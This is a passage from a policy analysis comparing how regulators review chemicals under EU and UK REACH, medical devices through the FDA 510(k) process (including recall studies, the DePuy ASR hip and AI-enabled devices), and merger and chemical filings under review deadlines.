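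| Substances added to the list of very high concern | 44 |
| Restriction proposals received | 14 |
| Opinions on restrictions completed | 11 |

The table doesn't follow one set of chemicals. A substance restricted in 2024 may have been registered in 2010, and many of the classified ones were known to be hazardous before REACH existed. The rows also count different things, since one substance can have dozens of registrations and one restriction can cover thousands of substances. With those cautions, the table shows that the register receives thousands of filings and produces about three restriction proposals a year.

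National authorities usually recommend further controls after an in-depth evaluation, as they did in 12 of the 14 they concluded in 2025. But they started only ten new evaluations that year. The limit seems to be how many substances they can work through. The Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026) reports that ECHA counts the volume of substances still awaiting full evaluation among its remaining problems.

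The legal time limits for going from a demand for data to a draft restriction add up to almost three and a half years if nothing is delayed. ECHA may spend 12 months preparing a draft demand for data, and the company and then the national authorities have 30 days each to comment. An authority that wants a restriction has 12 months to write the proposal, ECHA's scientific committees have another 12 to give their opinions, and the Commission has three to draft the law. Two years for a company to run a reproduction study brings the total to more than five years, during which the chemical stays on sale unless a national authority steps in.

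Large cases take longer. In January 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group, because regulating them one at a time would be unworkable. The proposal covers some 10,000 compounds, and ECHA expects to send its final opinion to the Commission by the end of 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. This stage normally has a one-year limit but will have taken almost four, and the Commission must then draft the restriction and Parliament must scrutinize it. The PFAS case is the largest ECHA has ever handled, so its pace is a poor guide to an ordinary restriction. But restricting a whole group has the advantage that a company can't avoid the rule by switching to an untested relative.

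GenX allows a rough comparison of the American and European systems. EPA restricted it largely because of its chemical structure, more than ten years before the EU added it to the list of substances of very high concern in July 2019.

### Imports that nobody registered

European inspectors have also looked for chemicals that companies have not registered. In a project that ECHA's enforcement network reported on in 2025, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imported goods. One in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures, such as paints or cleaning products, lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Of the restricted substances they checked, 16% did not comply with the rules.

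The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) describes the controls as targeted. Inspectors went where they expected problems, so the one-third figure does not apply to all imports. A missing registration also doesn't mean that the chemical is unknown to ECHA, because the duty to register falls on each importer and another company may well have registered the same substance with a full set of data. Some of the failures may come from importers who don't know what is in the mixture they buy, because the recipe belongs to the foreign supplier.

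Even so, this is a rare direct measure of whether companies file at all. If a third of the substances in a suspicious group of shipments have no registration, then at most two-thirds of the substances in that group are covered, even before considering the quality of the data. REACH relies on companies knowing their duty to register, and the inspectors concluded that importers need to learn about it before the goods arrive.

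The project's one encouraging result was that when inspectors caught non-compliant goods before customs released them, they almost always kept them out or made the importer fix the problem first. Stopping a shipment at a port is much easier than recalling it from shops. But consumers now order directly from foreign sellers, and according to the Council's paper, the large number of small parcels makes it hard to inspect often enough.

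### Great Britain's register

Great Britain left the European system at the start of 2021 and set up its own, UK REACH, with nearly the same text. Britain did not get the data in ECHA's database. To keep trade going, the government let companies carry over their existing registrations with little more than basic details and supply the data later. HSE reports that, for this reason, most of the files it held at the end of 2025 contained little data.

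The deadlines for supplying the data were 27 October of 2026, 2028 and 2030, depending on a chemical's tonnage and hazards. In December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move them to 2029, 2030 and 2031, according to *EU REACH regulation*, an article in C&I, the Society of Chemical Industry's magazine. On that timetable, companies will have sold some chemicals for a decade under a British registration with hardly any evidence behind it. HSE can use the register to find out who sells these chemicals and whom to contact in an emergency, but it doesn't have the data to identify their hazards.

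HSE has therefore concentrated its checks on novel substances, those that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021, because their files must be complete from the start. Companies had submitted 116 of these by the end of 2025. HSE had finished checking 51, or 44%, a much higher proportion than ECHA has checked of its far larger stock. HSE asked for more data in 11 cases.

The failure rate of 22% is much lower than the German figures, but most of the 51 files were in the lowest tonnage band, where the rules require the least information. HSE requested data in 8 of 40 cases in that band and in 3 of 8 in the next band up. In 2025, 6 of its 13 completed checks led to requests. Some companies had cited studies that were still under way, and others had used computer predictions without providing the documents needed to judge whether the model suited the chemical.

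HSE has also been slowest with the highest-volume products. It had finished one of the six files for volumes above 1,000 tonnes, though three more were in progress. Larger files contain more studies and take longer to read, so an agency that wants to report many completed checks has some incentive to start with the small ones.

A company asked both Britain's HSE and the EU's ECHA, which work from almost identical laws, to approve a proposed test of whether a tin compound causes genetic damage. HSE asked for a test on cells in a dish, and ECHA asked for one on live animals. The company ran the animal test for the EU, and HSE accepted the result as meeting its own requirement. The disagreement did little harm in this case, but if experts can differ over which test is needed, whether a file is judged "adequate" depends partly on who reads it.

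### The revision that the Commission dropped

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to deal with poor files. Its plans went through several drafts, and three of the proposals would have changed what a registration is:

- A registration would expire after ten years. At present it has no end date, according to H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*.
- ECHA could carry out further completeness checks whenever it chose.
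- ECHA could revoke a registration that broke the rules. ChemRadar's *Official Announcement* adds that companies would also have had to notify or register polymers, which are now exempt.

Expiry matters because companies neglect their registration files. They are legally required to update the files when new information appears, but the Food Packaging Forum quotes a 2019 finding, cited by ECHA, that 18% of companies were breaching this duty and 55% had no system for making updates. A company that does nothing currently keeps its right to sell, but would lose it if registrations expired.

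The power to revoke registrations would have mattered more than the ten-year limit. Currently, when a company ignores a demand for data, ECHA passes the case to a national authority, as it did for about 72 substances in 2025, and the registration stays valid until someone acts. The draft would have let ECHA end the registration itself. Expiry alone might have achieved less than one would expect. There are about 68,500 files, judging by ECHA's totals, so a ten-year limit would bring in roughly 7,000 renewals a year. If ECHA checked these only for completeness, a bad read-across argument would pass again.

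The Commission has since set these plans aside. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the draft on September 26, 2025. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that companies need legal certainty at the moment. The chemical industry had complained about high energy costs and foreign competitors who ignore EU rules, and several governments, notably Germany's, had pressed the Commission to leave the law alone.

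The Commission instead intends to amend the technical annexes, which it can do with a committee of national officials and without reopening the law. The annexes set the data requirements, so the Commission could still demand more tests for chemicals in the lowest tonnage bands or add newer hazards, such as hormone disruption. It has also promised stricter enforcement against imports, without giving details. Amending the annexes could improve future files, but a company would still get its registration number before anyone had judged the data.

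## Comparison with earlier products: clearance of medical devices

In the United States, FDA staff evaluate a medical device's file before sales begin. For most of the devices they review, they ask whether the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate, rather than whether it is safe in its own right.

### Listing, clearance and approval

Every company that makes devices for the US market has to register its factories with the FDA each year, pay a fee and list the devices it makes. The FDA does not review the products at this stage. It uses the entries to keep track of what is on sale, who makes it and where to send inspectors. Under FDA rules, presenting registration as official approval is misbranding.

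Most moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps, need a 510(k) clearance. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, for which the company must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) counts 3,554 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024, against 69 applications for premarket approval or for a major extension of an existing approval.

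The gap in cost is similar. HealthLeaders quotes an older estimate that the FDA spends $18,200 to review a 510(k) and $870,000 to review an application for full approval. At those rates, reviewing the 510(k)s of fiscal 2024 would cost the agency about $65 million, and reviewing the same devices for full approval would cost $3.1 billion. Any proposal to abolish the 510(k) has to account for that extra cost.

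Many simple devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, need neither clearance nor approval, though their makers still have to list them and follow manufacturing rules. The FDA grants these exemptions by type of product. Product type is a better guide to risk than the price of a merger or the tonnage of a chemical, because the agency can look at how a type has performed before exempting it. An exemption lapses if a new version has a different purpose or works on a different scientific principle, but the company is the first to judge whether it does.

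If a new device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can ask the FDA for De Novo classification. Reviewers then judge whether general rules and special conditions are enough to make the device safe and effective. If the FDA grants the request, other companies can then use the device as a predicate.

### How a 510(k) works

Suppose a company has designed an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein at a set rate. The pump's new feature is software that adjusts the rate based on a sensor reading.

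The company starts by choosing its own predicate, as it does with read-across in Europe. It can pick any device legally marketed in the US, including one that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when the modern device law took effect, and it can cite more than one. It may not use a device that the FDA or a court has forced off the market, but it can usually use one that the maker recalled or stopped selling.

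The reviewer then works through a series of questions.

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it is not equivalent.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the device is not equivalent.
4. If they don't, do the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

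Most disputes are about the third question. A battery-powered pump and a plug-in pump raise the same question of whether the drug keeps flowing when the power fails. A pump that sets its own dose arguably raises a new question, because the predicate's safety depended on a nurse choosing the rate.

The data come mostly from laboratory tests. Engineers run the pump for thousands of hours, check its accuracy, test its software and expose cells to its plastics. The FDA may ask for clinical data when such tests can't answer the fourth question, but it says fewer than one in ten 510(k)s contain any. Little is published later, either. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a check of 1,000 randomly chosen cleared devices that found published research on only 17.5% of them.

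If the file leaves something unanswered, the reviewer asks for more information and puts the review on hold. According to *FDA Additional Information Request Response*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, the company has 180 days to reply. If it doesn't, the FDA deletes the filing. At the end of the review, the FDA either clears the device or finds it not substantially equivalent. It can also require a warning in the labeling if it expects doctors to use the device for a purpose it hasn't reviewed. A company whose device isn't cleared can file again with better data, try De Novo classification or apply for full approval.

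After clearance, the company decides whether a change to the device could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it thinks so, it files a new 510(k). Otherwise it records its reasoning in its own files and makes the change, so some changes never reach a reviewer.

### What reviewers change

The FDA's figures follow each year's filings to their outcome. The table shows where they stood on June 30, 2026.

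| Outcome | Filed in fiscal 2024 | Filed in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 3,554 | 3,966 |
| Turned back at the first completeness check | 189 (5.4%) | 281 (7.2%) |
| Accepted for review, at once or later | 3,462 | 3,867 |
| Cleared | 2,886 | 3,234 |
| Found not equivalent | 141 | 143 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 230 | 229 |
| Deleted | 195 | 157 |
| Pending or closed in another way | 10 | 104 |

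The first check mostly catches incomplete paperwork. The share of filings turned back fell from 20.5% in fiscal 2023 to 5.4% the next year, when the FDA began requiring an electronic template that prompts companies for each required item. The FDA has since accepted 243 of the 281 filings it turned back in fiscal 2025.

The FDA finds only about 4% of accepted filings not equivalent to an earlier product. Counting withdrawn and deleted filings as well raises the fiscal 2024 figure to 16%, though some companies may have abandoned theirs for commercial reasons.

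Requests for more information are much more common than refusals. The quarterly update gives an average of 1.69 review cycles but not the number of requests. Since a second cycle begins only after a request, at most 69% of decided filings can have had one. Innolitics puts the share at about two-thirds of submissions. The FDA's data on delays support a similar figure, because at least 60% of decided filings spent 18 days or more waiting for the company.

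The FDA asked for more on about two-thirds of the 3,027 filings from fiscal 2024 that reached a decision, or about 2,000. Even if these include every filing it refused, the FDA cleared more than 1,800 devices after asking the company for something else. The company may have run another test, rewritten the instructions or narrowed the claimed use. Review probably has most of its effect through these changes, but the FDA doesn't publish how many requests led to a safer device and how many only to a clearer filing. The FDA (2025) told industry negotiators that its reviewers now state a basis for 90% of the shortcomings they raise, but this figure describes the quality of the letters, not of the devices.

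The intervention rate for the 510(k) is therefore 4%, 16% or nearly 70%, depending on whether withdrawals and requests count.

De Novo requests, which are for devices without a predicate, succeed much less often than 510(k)s. Of the 71 De Novo requests filed in fiscal 2024 that FDA had closed by September 2025, the agency granted 29, declined 18 and deleted 12, and companies withdrew the other 12. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 83% for 510(k)s filed in the same year. The gap is partly because novel devices are harder to judge and their makers often have less experience. But the legal test plausibly explains a good part of it too, since a company with a predicate has to show only that its product is no worse than the predicate.

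### Why 71% is not a failure rate

A recall usually begins with the company, which may remove a product, repair it or send users a warning. The FDA then sorts recalls into three classes. Class I is for defects with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death.

In the best-known study of recalls, *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through the 510(k) process, 21 (19%) had gone through full approval, and 8 had been exempt from review.

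The FDA had cleared 71% of the recalled devices through the 510(k). This is not the 510(k)'s failure rate, which would be the number of cleared devices that companies later recalled divided by the total number cleared. Since the 510(k) handles most of the devices that the FDA reviews, most recalled devices would have gone through it even if it worked well.

The comparison reverses after adjusting for the number of devices in each group. HMP Global Learning Network's summary of the study says that only 1% of devices go through full approval, yet they made up 19% of the serious recalls. If filing counts for fiscal 2024 are a rough guide to the relative numbers, a fully approved device was more than ten times as likely as a cleared one to have a serious recall. The higher rate doesn't make full approval the worse review, because heart valves and defibrillators can kill when they fail, whereas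 a faulty thermometer seldom does, and the FDA follows approved devices more closely after sale.

The eight exempt devices account for about 7% of serious recalls, the share that no premarket filing could have prevented. That is far lower than the half of dialysis mergers that fell under the reporting threshold, so by this measure the FDA has chosen its exemptions fairly well.

Later studies have measured recalls as a share of cleared devices. Everhart and colleagues (2023), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), found that 4,007 (11.4%) of 35,176 devices the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018 had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 with the recall database and found recalls for 197 (6.2%), including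 Class I recalls for 11 (0.3% of all the devices).

A recall is an imperfect sign that reviewers missed something. A factory can make a defective batch of a soundly designed device years after clearance, and reviewers could not have found that defect in the 510(k).

### Recalled predicates

Everhart and colleagues mainly studied what predicts a recall. They used software to extract the predicates from each filing and found that 6.1% of devices cited a predicate with a recall still open at the time. This includes 4.3% with one open recall; the others had two or more. The average recall rate was 11.4%, and devices whose predicates had three or more open recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves.

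In a companion paper in the same issue of JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices with such predicates were about six times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall.

Both results are associations. A company often uses its own previous model as the predicate, so the old and new devices may share a supplier, a factory and a habit of reporting problems promptly. Some types of device, such as ventilators, also have more serious recalls than others for reasons unrelated to the choice of predicate. Banning recalled predicates might therefore prevent fewer failures than the sixfold figure would lead one to expect. But the FDA can still use a predicate's recalls as a warning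 sign, since a reviewer can look them up in minutes.

The 156 recalls also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. There were about 31 a year, and the FDA finds about 141 devices a year not equivalent. If every refused device would have caused harm as serious as a Class I recall, the regime would be catching 82% of such devices. If only one in ten would have, it would be catching 31%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the FDA often refuses devices for insufficient data. Neither estimate counts the devices that companies fixed after a request for more information, which could raise the rate considerably, or the harmful devices that nobody recalled.

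### The DePuy ASR hip

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic socket. The ASR XL had a large metal ball in a shallow metal cup. As the surfaces rubbed, they could shed cobalt and chromium particles, which damaged muscle and bone around the joint in many patients. In August 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR hips, which surgeons had by then put into about 93,000 people worldwide. British data showed that about one in eight patients needed a second operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips.

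DePuy had not tested the ASR XL in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States, and 510(k) clearance didn't require one. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices and more than five decades to metal-on-metal hips from before the 1976 law. Surgeons had largely replaced those early hips with metal-on-plastic ones, but the early hips were still legal predicates because nobody had forced them off the market.

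The ASR XL hip implant came from a series of changes that each looked small. The early hips established that a metal ball could move against a metal cup. Later filings changed the size of the ball, the shape of the cup or the way the parts joined, and each cited the ones before it. DePuy then combined a cup designed for hip resurfacing, an operation that caps the patient's own thigh bone, with a large ball on a standard stem. A reviewer could find an earlier device similar to the ASR XL in each feature, but no trial had tested the combination in patients.

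*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for the accumulation of small changes in materials, power source or site in the body over repeated clearances. The paper lists metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh among the results. According to HealthLeaders, Zuckerman and colleagues also pointed out that the idea of equivalence had expanded over the years to cover different materials and mechanisms of action.

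An invented example shows why careful reviewers might not notice a gradual decline. Suppose that 5% of patients with a certain hip need a second operation within five years, and that each new model is 10% worse than the one before, so the next has a rate of 5.5%. A trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a laboratory rig might never show it. After ten such steps the rate is 5% × 1.1¹⁰, or 13%. Real models can also be better than their predicates, and the ASR XL's trouble came largely from particular features of its cup, so the real decline was probably much less steady than in this example. But small declines can still add up in this way under any regime that compares each product with the latest one and never with a fixed standard.

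The hip also came close to being one product tested under two regimes. DePuy wanted to sell the resurfacing version in the United States too, which required full approval with clinical data. In August 2009 the FDA told DePuy that it could not approve that version on the evidence submitted, *The New York Times* reported in 2012. The other version, which used the same cup, stayed on sale. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because reviewers in 2009 had several years of patients' results that didn't exist in 2005. But only the full-approval route required DePuy to produce such results.

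Joint registries did more than either review to expose the problem. Registries in Australia and Britain record nearly every hip operation and whether the patient later needs another, which made it possible to compare the ASR with its competitors. DePuy withdrew the hips in Australia in late 2009, months before the worldwide recall. The United States had no such national registry at the time.

In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of some 8,000 American patients over its ASR hip implant. The patients could sue partly because the implant had been cleared through the 510(k) process rather than fully approved. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance does not block most state lawsuits over a device's design, because the FDA has judged only whether the device is equivalent to an earlier one, not whether it is safe. In 2008 it held that full approval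 blocks many such lawsuits. A company with a cleared device therefore keeps more of the legal risk, which may deter some bad designs that the review would let through.

### Devices that use AI

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts AI devices that the FDA has cleared for sale, 78% of them in radiology. Most analyze scans, for example by marking a suspected stroke so a doctor looks at it sooner. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a program trained on one hospital's scans can cite a program trained on another's as the earlier product for comparison.

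Two studies have counted how many of these devices were recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices up to August 2024 and found recalls for 43. The studies are not independent, because both used versions of the same FDA list.

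| Group of devices | Number | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 510(k) devices cleared 2003–2018 (Everhart and colleagues) | 35,176 | 4,007 | 11.4% |
| Plastic surgery devices cleared 2008–2023 (Dhawan and colleagues) | 3,194 | 197 | 6.2% |
| AI-enabled devices (Lee and colleagues) | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| AI-enabled devices (Ren and colleagues) | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

The low share of AI-enabled devices recalled so far may understate the risk, because many of the devices are recent and have had little time to fail. Lee and colleagues allow for this and estimate that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. They also report that 43% of the recalls came in the first year after clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. However, the 43% is a share of recalls, not devices, and all 182 recalls came from 60 devices, so a few products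 with many recalls may explain much of the early concentration.

Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls. Testing on patients' data before clearance might reveal such errors. Lee and colleagues found that devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

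Much of that threefold gap disappears when Ren and colleagues adjust for other features. For a typical device, their model gives a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Whether the product included hardware mattered most. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. A scanner has more parts that can break, and users may also be less likely to trace a wrong answer to a program than a burnt cable to a machine. With only 43 recalled devices, the data can't separate these explanations.

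Few of the files would have helped a reviewer much. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, found that only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 had details of the study's design. These figures come from public summaries, and companies may have sent the FDA more than they published.

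### The Institute of Medicine's criticism

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, to examine the 510(k). The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, came out in July 2011 and went further than the agency wanted. The committee concluded that the 510(k) generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so while equivalence remained the legal test. Chains of predicates lead back to devices on sale in 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. The committee recommended that the FDA design a replacement instead of trying to improve the process, with better tracking of devices after sale. It said it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe, because the information needed to judge that didn't exist.

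The FDA replied that it was open to ideas but did not think the 510(k) should be eliminated. AdvaMed, the device industry's main trade group, dismissed the report, saying it would replace a working system with an undefined one. Defenders could also cite Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who had told Congress that more than 99.5% of 510(k) filings did not lead to a Class I recall.

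Hall's figure is consistent with the recall studies and fairly counters the view that cleared devices are mostly dangerous, but it doesn't answer the committee. Most new devices are small variations on harmless ones and would have a good record even without review, so the figure reflects the safety of the products more than the quality of the review. AdvaMed's point about cost was better, because the committee did not say what would replace clearance, and full approval for every device would cost the FDA alone billions of dollars a year.

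Congress kept the 510(k), and the FDA has changed it in pieces. Even before the institute reported, the agency had put off some of its toughest proposals under pressure from device makers, according to the press report *Device Review Process Faulted*. Later changes include these:

- In 2012 Congress let companies request De Novo classification directly. Before that they first had to file a 510(k) and fail.
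- In 2014 the FDA ruled out "split predicates", in which a company cites one device for its purpose and a different one for its technology.
- In 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal hips, eleven years after clearing the ASR XL. It did the same that year for mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining products off the market.
- In 2019 it opened an optional route in which makers of certain well-understood devices show that they meet set performance criteria.
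- In 2023 it published draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

The performance criteria address drift most directly, because every device has to meet the same standard however many generations came before it. They suit products whose failures engineers already understand, such as catheters, but would be hard to write for a new kind of implant. In 2018 the FDA also considered drawing attention to devices with predicates more than ten years old, which then accounted for nearly 20% of clearances. Newer predicates would bring in newer technology, but they could also lengthen the chain of comparisons, since each device would be compared with a more recent one.

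### The European device database

The European Union doesn't use predicates in this way. A company selling anything but the simplest devices needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that a member state authorizes to check devices against the EU's requirements. Since May 28, 2026, manufacturers have also had to register themselves and their new devices, each with a unique identifier, in EUDAMED, a public database that includes certificates. This registration is in addition to the review, much like device listing in the United States.

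The first compulsory parts of the database did not include accident reports, so safety notices remain scattered across national websites. Ren and colleagues had to collect them from the sites of 18 countries. Their search for AI-enabled devices returned 909 notices, of which 179 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant results.

Companies had recalled seven (28%) of the 25 devices that appeared in the European notices but not in the FDA's injury and malfunction reports. Among the 826 devices that appeared in neither, companies had recalled 22, or 2.7%. Part of this link is circular, because a company that recalls a device in the United States will often notify its European customers too, and the study didn't establish which came first. If some of the notices came first, an American reviewer who read them would have had a warning that was in neither the 510(k) nor the FDA's reports.

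## Deadlines, staff and what happens when the regulator does not act

The FDA had to make a decision before DePuy could sell the ASR XL hip, whereas a US merger can go ahead if regulators don't object in time. When a regulator is short of staff, the rule for a missed deadline determines whether the company bears the delay or the public bears the risk of going without a full review.

| Regime | Time for a first decision | If the regulator has not acted by then | What lengthens the wait |
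|---|---|---|---|
| US merger | 30 days | The companies may close the deal | Refiling, a second request, a timing agreement |
| New chemical in the US, until 2016 | 90 days | The company could start production | An extension, or a suspension that the company accepts |
| New chemical in the US, since 2016 | 90 days | The company keeps waiting for a finding | The same |
| 510(k) device | 90 days (an FDA goal) | The company keeps waiting for a clearance letter | A hold while the company answers questions |
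| Chemical under REACH | Three weeks | The company may start, unless ECHA has found the file incomplete | A request for missing items |

Under some notification regimes, a company may go ahead if the regulator does not object by a deadline. Congress ended this arrangement for new drugs in 1962, for devices in 1990 and for new chemicals in 2016, but has kept it for mergers.

### How both sides stretch the clock

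The official deadline is a poor guide to how long a review takes, because companies that expect a refusal would often rather wait, and reviewers with unanswered questions would rather pause the review than guess.

Merging companies have the firmest right to go ahead, but in the most contested cases they commonly give up part of that right by signing a timing agreement, which extends the final 30-day wait after a second request. Under the FTC's model, as the National Law Review describes it, the companies can't close for 60 days after complying with the request in simpler cases and 90 days or more in complex ones, and they must give 30 days' notice before closing. The FTC's *Model Timing Agreement* (2019) also adds a day for each day that a lapse in funding shuts the agency.

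Companies accept this delay because the agency controls how burdensome the investigation is. According to Jones Day's *US Antitrust Agencies Introduce Reforms* (2019), an agency will narrow the second request and limit the number of depositions in return for the delay, and may be less accommodating to companies that refuse. The delay also lets agency staff study the deal without preparing for trial at the same time.

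The Justice Department's new, faster procedure works on the same principle. The companies hand over a priority set of material, and the department tells them within 35 days whether it will close the investigation, narrow its demands or insist on all the material it requested. Morrison & Foerster points out that the 35 days begin only when both companies have certified that the priority set is complete, and that the procedure sets no deadline for that certification.

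Companies withdraw and refile earlier in the process. Suppose staff are nearly satisfied on day 28 but are waiting for two customers to call back. Without more time, they would have to send a second request just to keep the deal from closing. If the buyer withdraws and refiles, the 30 days start again and the companies may avoid months of document production.

The FDA's review clock for medical devices stops during a hold, so the agency can meet its 90-day goal on a filing that took most of a year. The company may prefer the delay to a refusal.

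EPA can extend its 90-day review of a chemical for cause, up to a total of 180 days. Beyond that, it relies on companies agreeing to suspend the review period. They have a strong reason to agree, because EPA could otherwise decide using the information it has, and a thin file usually leads to restrictions. Companies also lengthen reviews by sending new information after EPA has finished its assessment, which staff then have to redo. From July to October 2025, EPA completed 192 risk assessments, of which 53 (28%) were rework.

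### EPA's queue

On November 1, 2025, EPA had 446 notices under review. The agency was working on 302 of them, three-quarters of which were still in risk assessment. It was waiting for the companies on the other 144, in 86 cases to provide information and in 58 to sign an order.

On May 28, 2026, the American Chemistry Council counted 453 chemicals under EPA review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. The council treats all the late cases as EPA's backlog, but if the proportions from November 2025 still held, about a third were waiting for the company that submitted them.

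The queue is not shrinking much either. From July to October 2025, EPA received 69 notices and finished reviewing 57. It completed 148 in fiscal 2025, and at that pace 446 notices would take about three years. Beveridge & Diamond, which also counts exemption applications, reports 571 pending submissions on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January.

For companies, the main cost of waiting is the money tied up in the meantime. The American Chemistry Council says that producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants and supply contracts on the assumption that EPA will decide on time, and that some move research and launches abroad. It doesn't estimate the loss for a typical notice. As a rough guide, a company that pays 8% a year for its capital loses $4 million for each year that a $50 million plant sits unused. Many of the waiting chemicals will have required far less investment, and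 some of their sponsors may have lost interest, as companies often did under the old law.

EPA generally reviews notices in the order they arrive, but it now gives priority to those that qualify under an executive order on data centers, which lengthens the wait for the rest.

EPA can run so late because it faces little penalty for missing the deadline. It has to refund the filing fee, unless the company caused the delay, and it still has to make a finding. A company can also sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by a delay can ask a court to compel an action the law requires, though not one that Congress left to the agency's discretion. But the court can't order EPA to decide in the company's favor, and a company that sues will need the same reviewers for its next chemical.

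### What a filing costs and who pays

The rough figures below divide the two merger agencies' budget requests for fiscal 2027 by the 2,006 deals that companies reported in fiscal 2025. Both agencies receive every filing.

| | FTC, competition work | Justice Department, Antitrust Division |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $213.0 million | $244.8 million |
| Staff positions | 600 | 776 |
| Filings per staff position | 3.3 | 2.6 |
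| Budget per filing | $106,000 | $122,000 |

Together the agencies would spend about $228,000 per filing, compared with an older estimate of $18,200 for an FDA review of a 510(k). The merger figure is a ceiling, because the budgets also pay for work unrelated to filings. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* mentions monopoly cases against Google, Apple and Visa and more than 180 criminal investigations. It also reports that companies routinely produce millions of records in an investigation. Most of the merger money therefore presumably goes to the few deals that draw a second request, and the typical deal gets far less than $228,000 of review.

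Buyers cover all of this through filing fees, which rise with the size of the deal. The Justice Department expects $572.6 million in fees for fiscal 2027, to be split evenly with the FTC. The total is 25% more than the two agencies' combined antitrust budgets. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* puts its share at $286.3 million, which is $73 million more than it plans to spend on competition, so the fees would also help pay for its consumer protection work.

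Fee revenue rises with filings, but staffing may not. Fees protect the quality of review only if Congress lets the agency spend them on reviewers. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed cutting competition staff from 600 to 549, and Congress later gave the agency the total it had requested. Companies reported about 2,555 deals in fiscal 2026, by a preliminary count. If the FTC followed its plan, filings per member of its competition staff rose from 3.3 to about 4.7. The agency expected $301 million in merger fees that year and budgeted $189 million for competition.

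EPA's position is weaker, since its fees cover only part of the cost of its chemicals program and its power to charge them keeps expiring. That power was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding law extended it to December 11, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and Congress put off wider changes to TSCA as the midterm elections approached. EPA's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut about 61 TSCA posts.

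### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward FDA reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications within a set time. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The law doesn't require the FDA to meet this target, but Congress ties renewal of the fees to meeting it, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

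In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether this speed had made the drugs the FDA approved less safe. Of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3% of all others.

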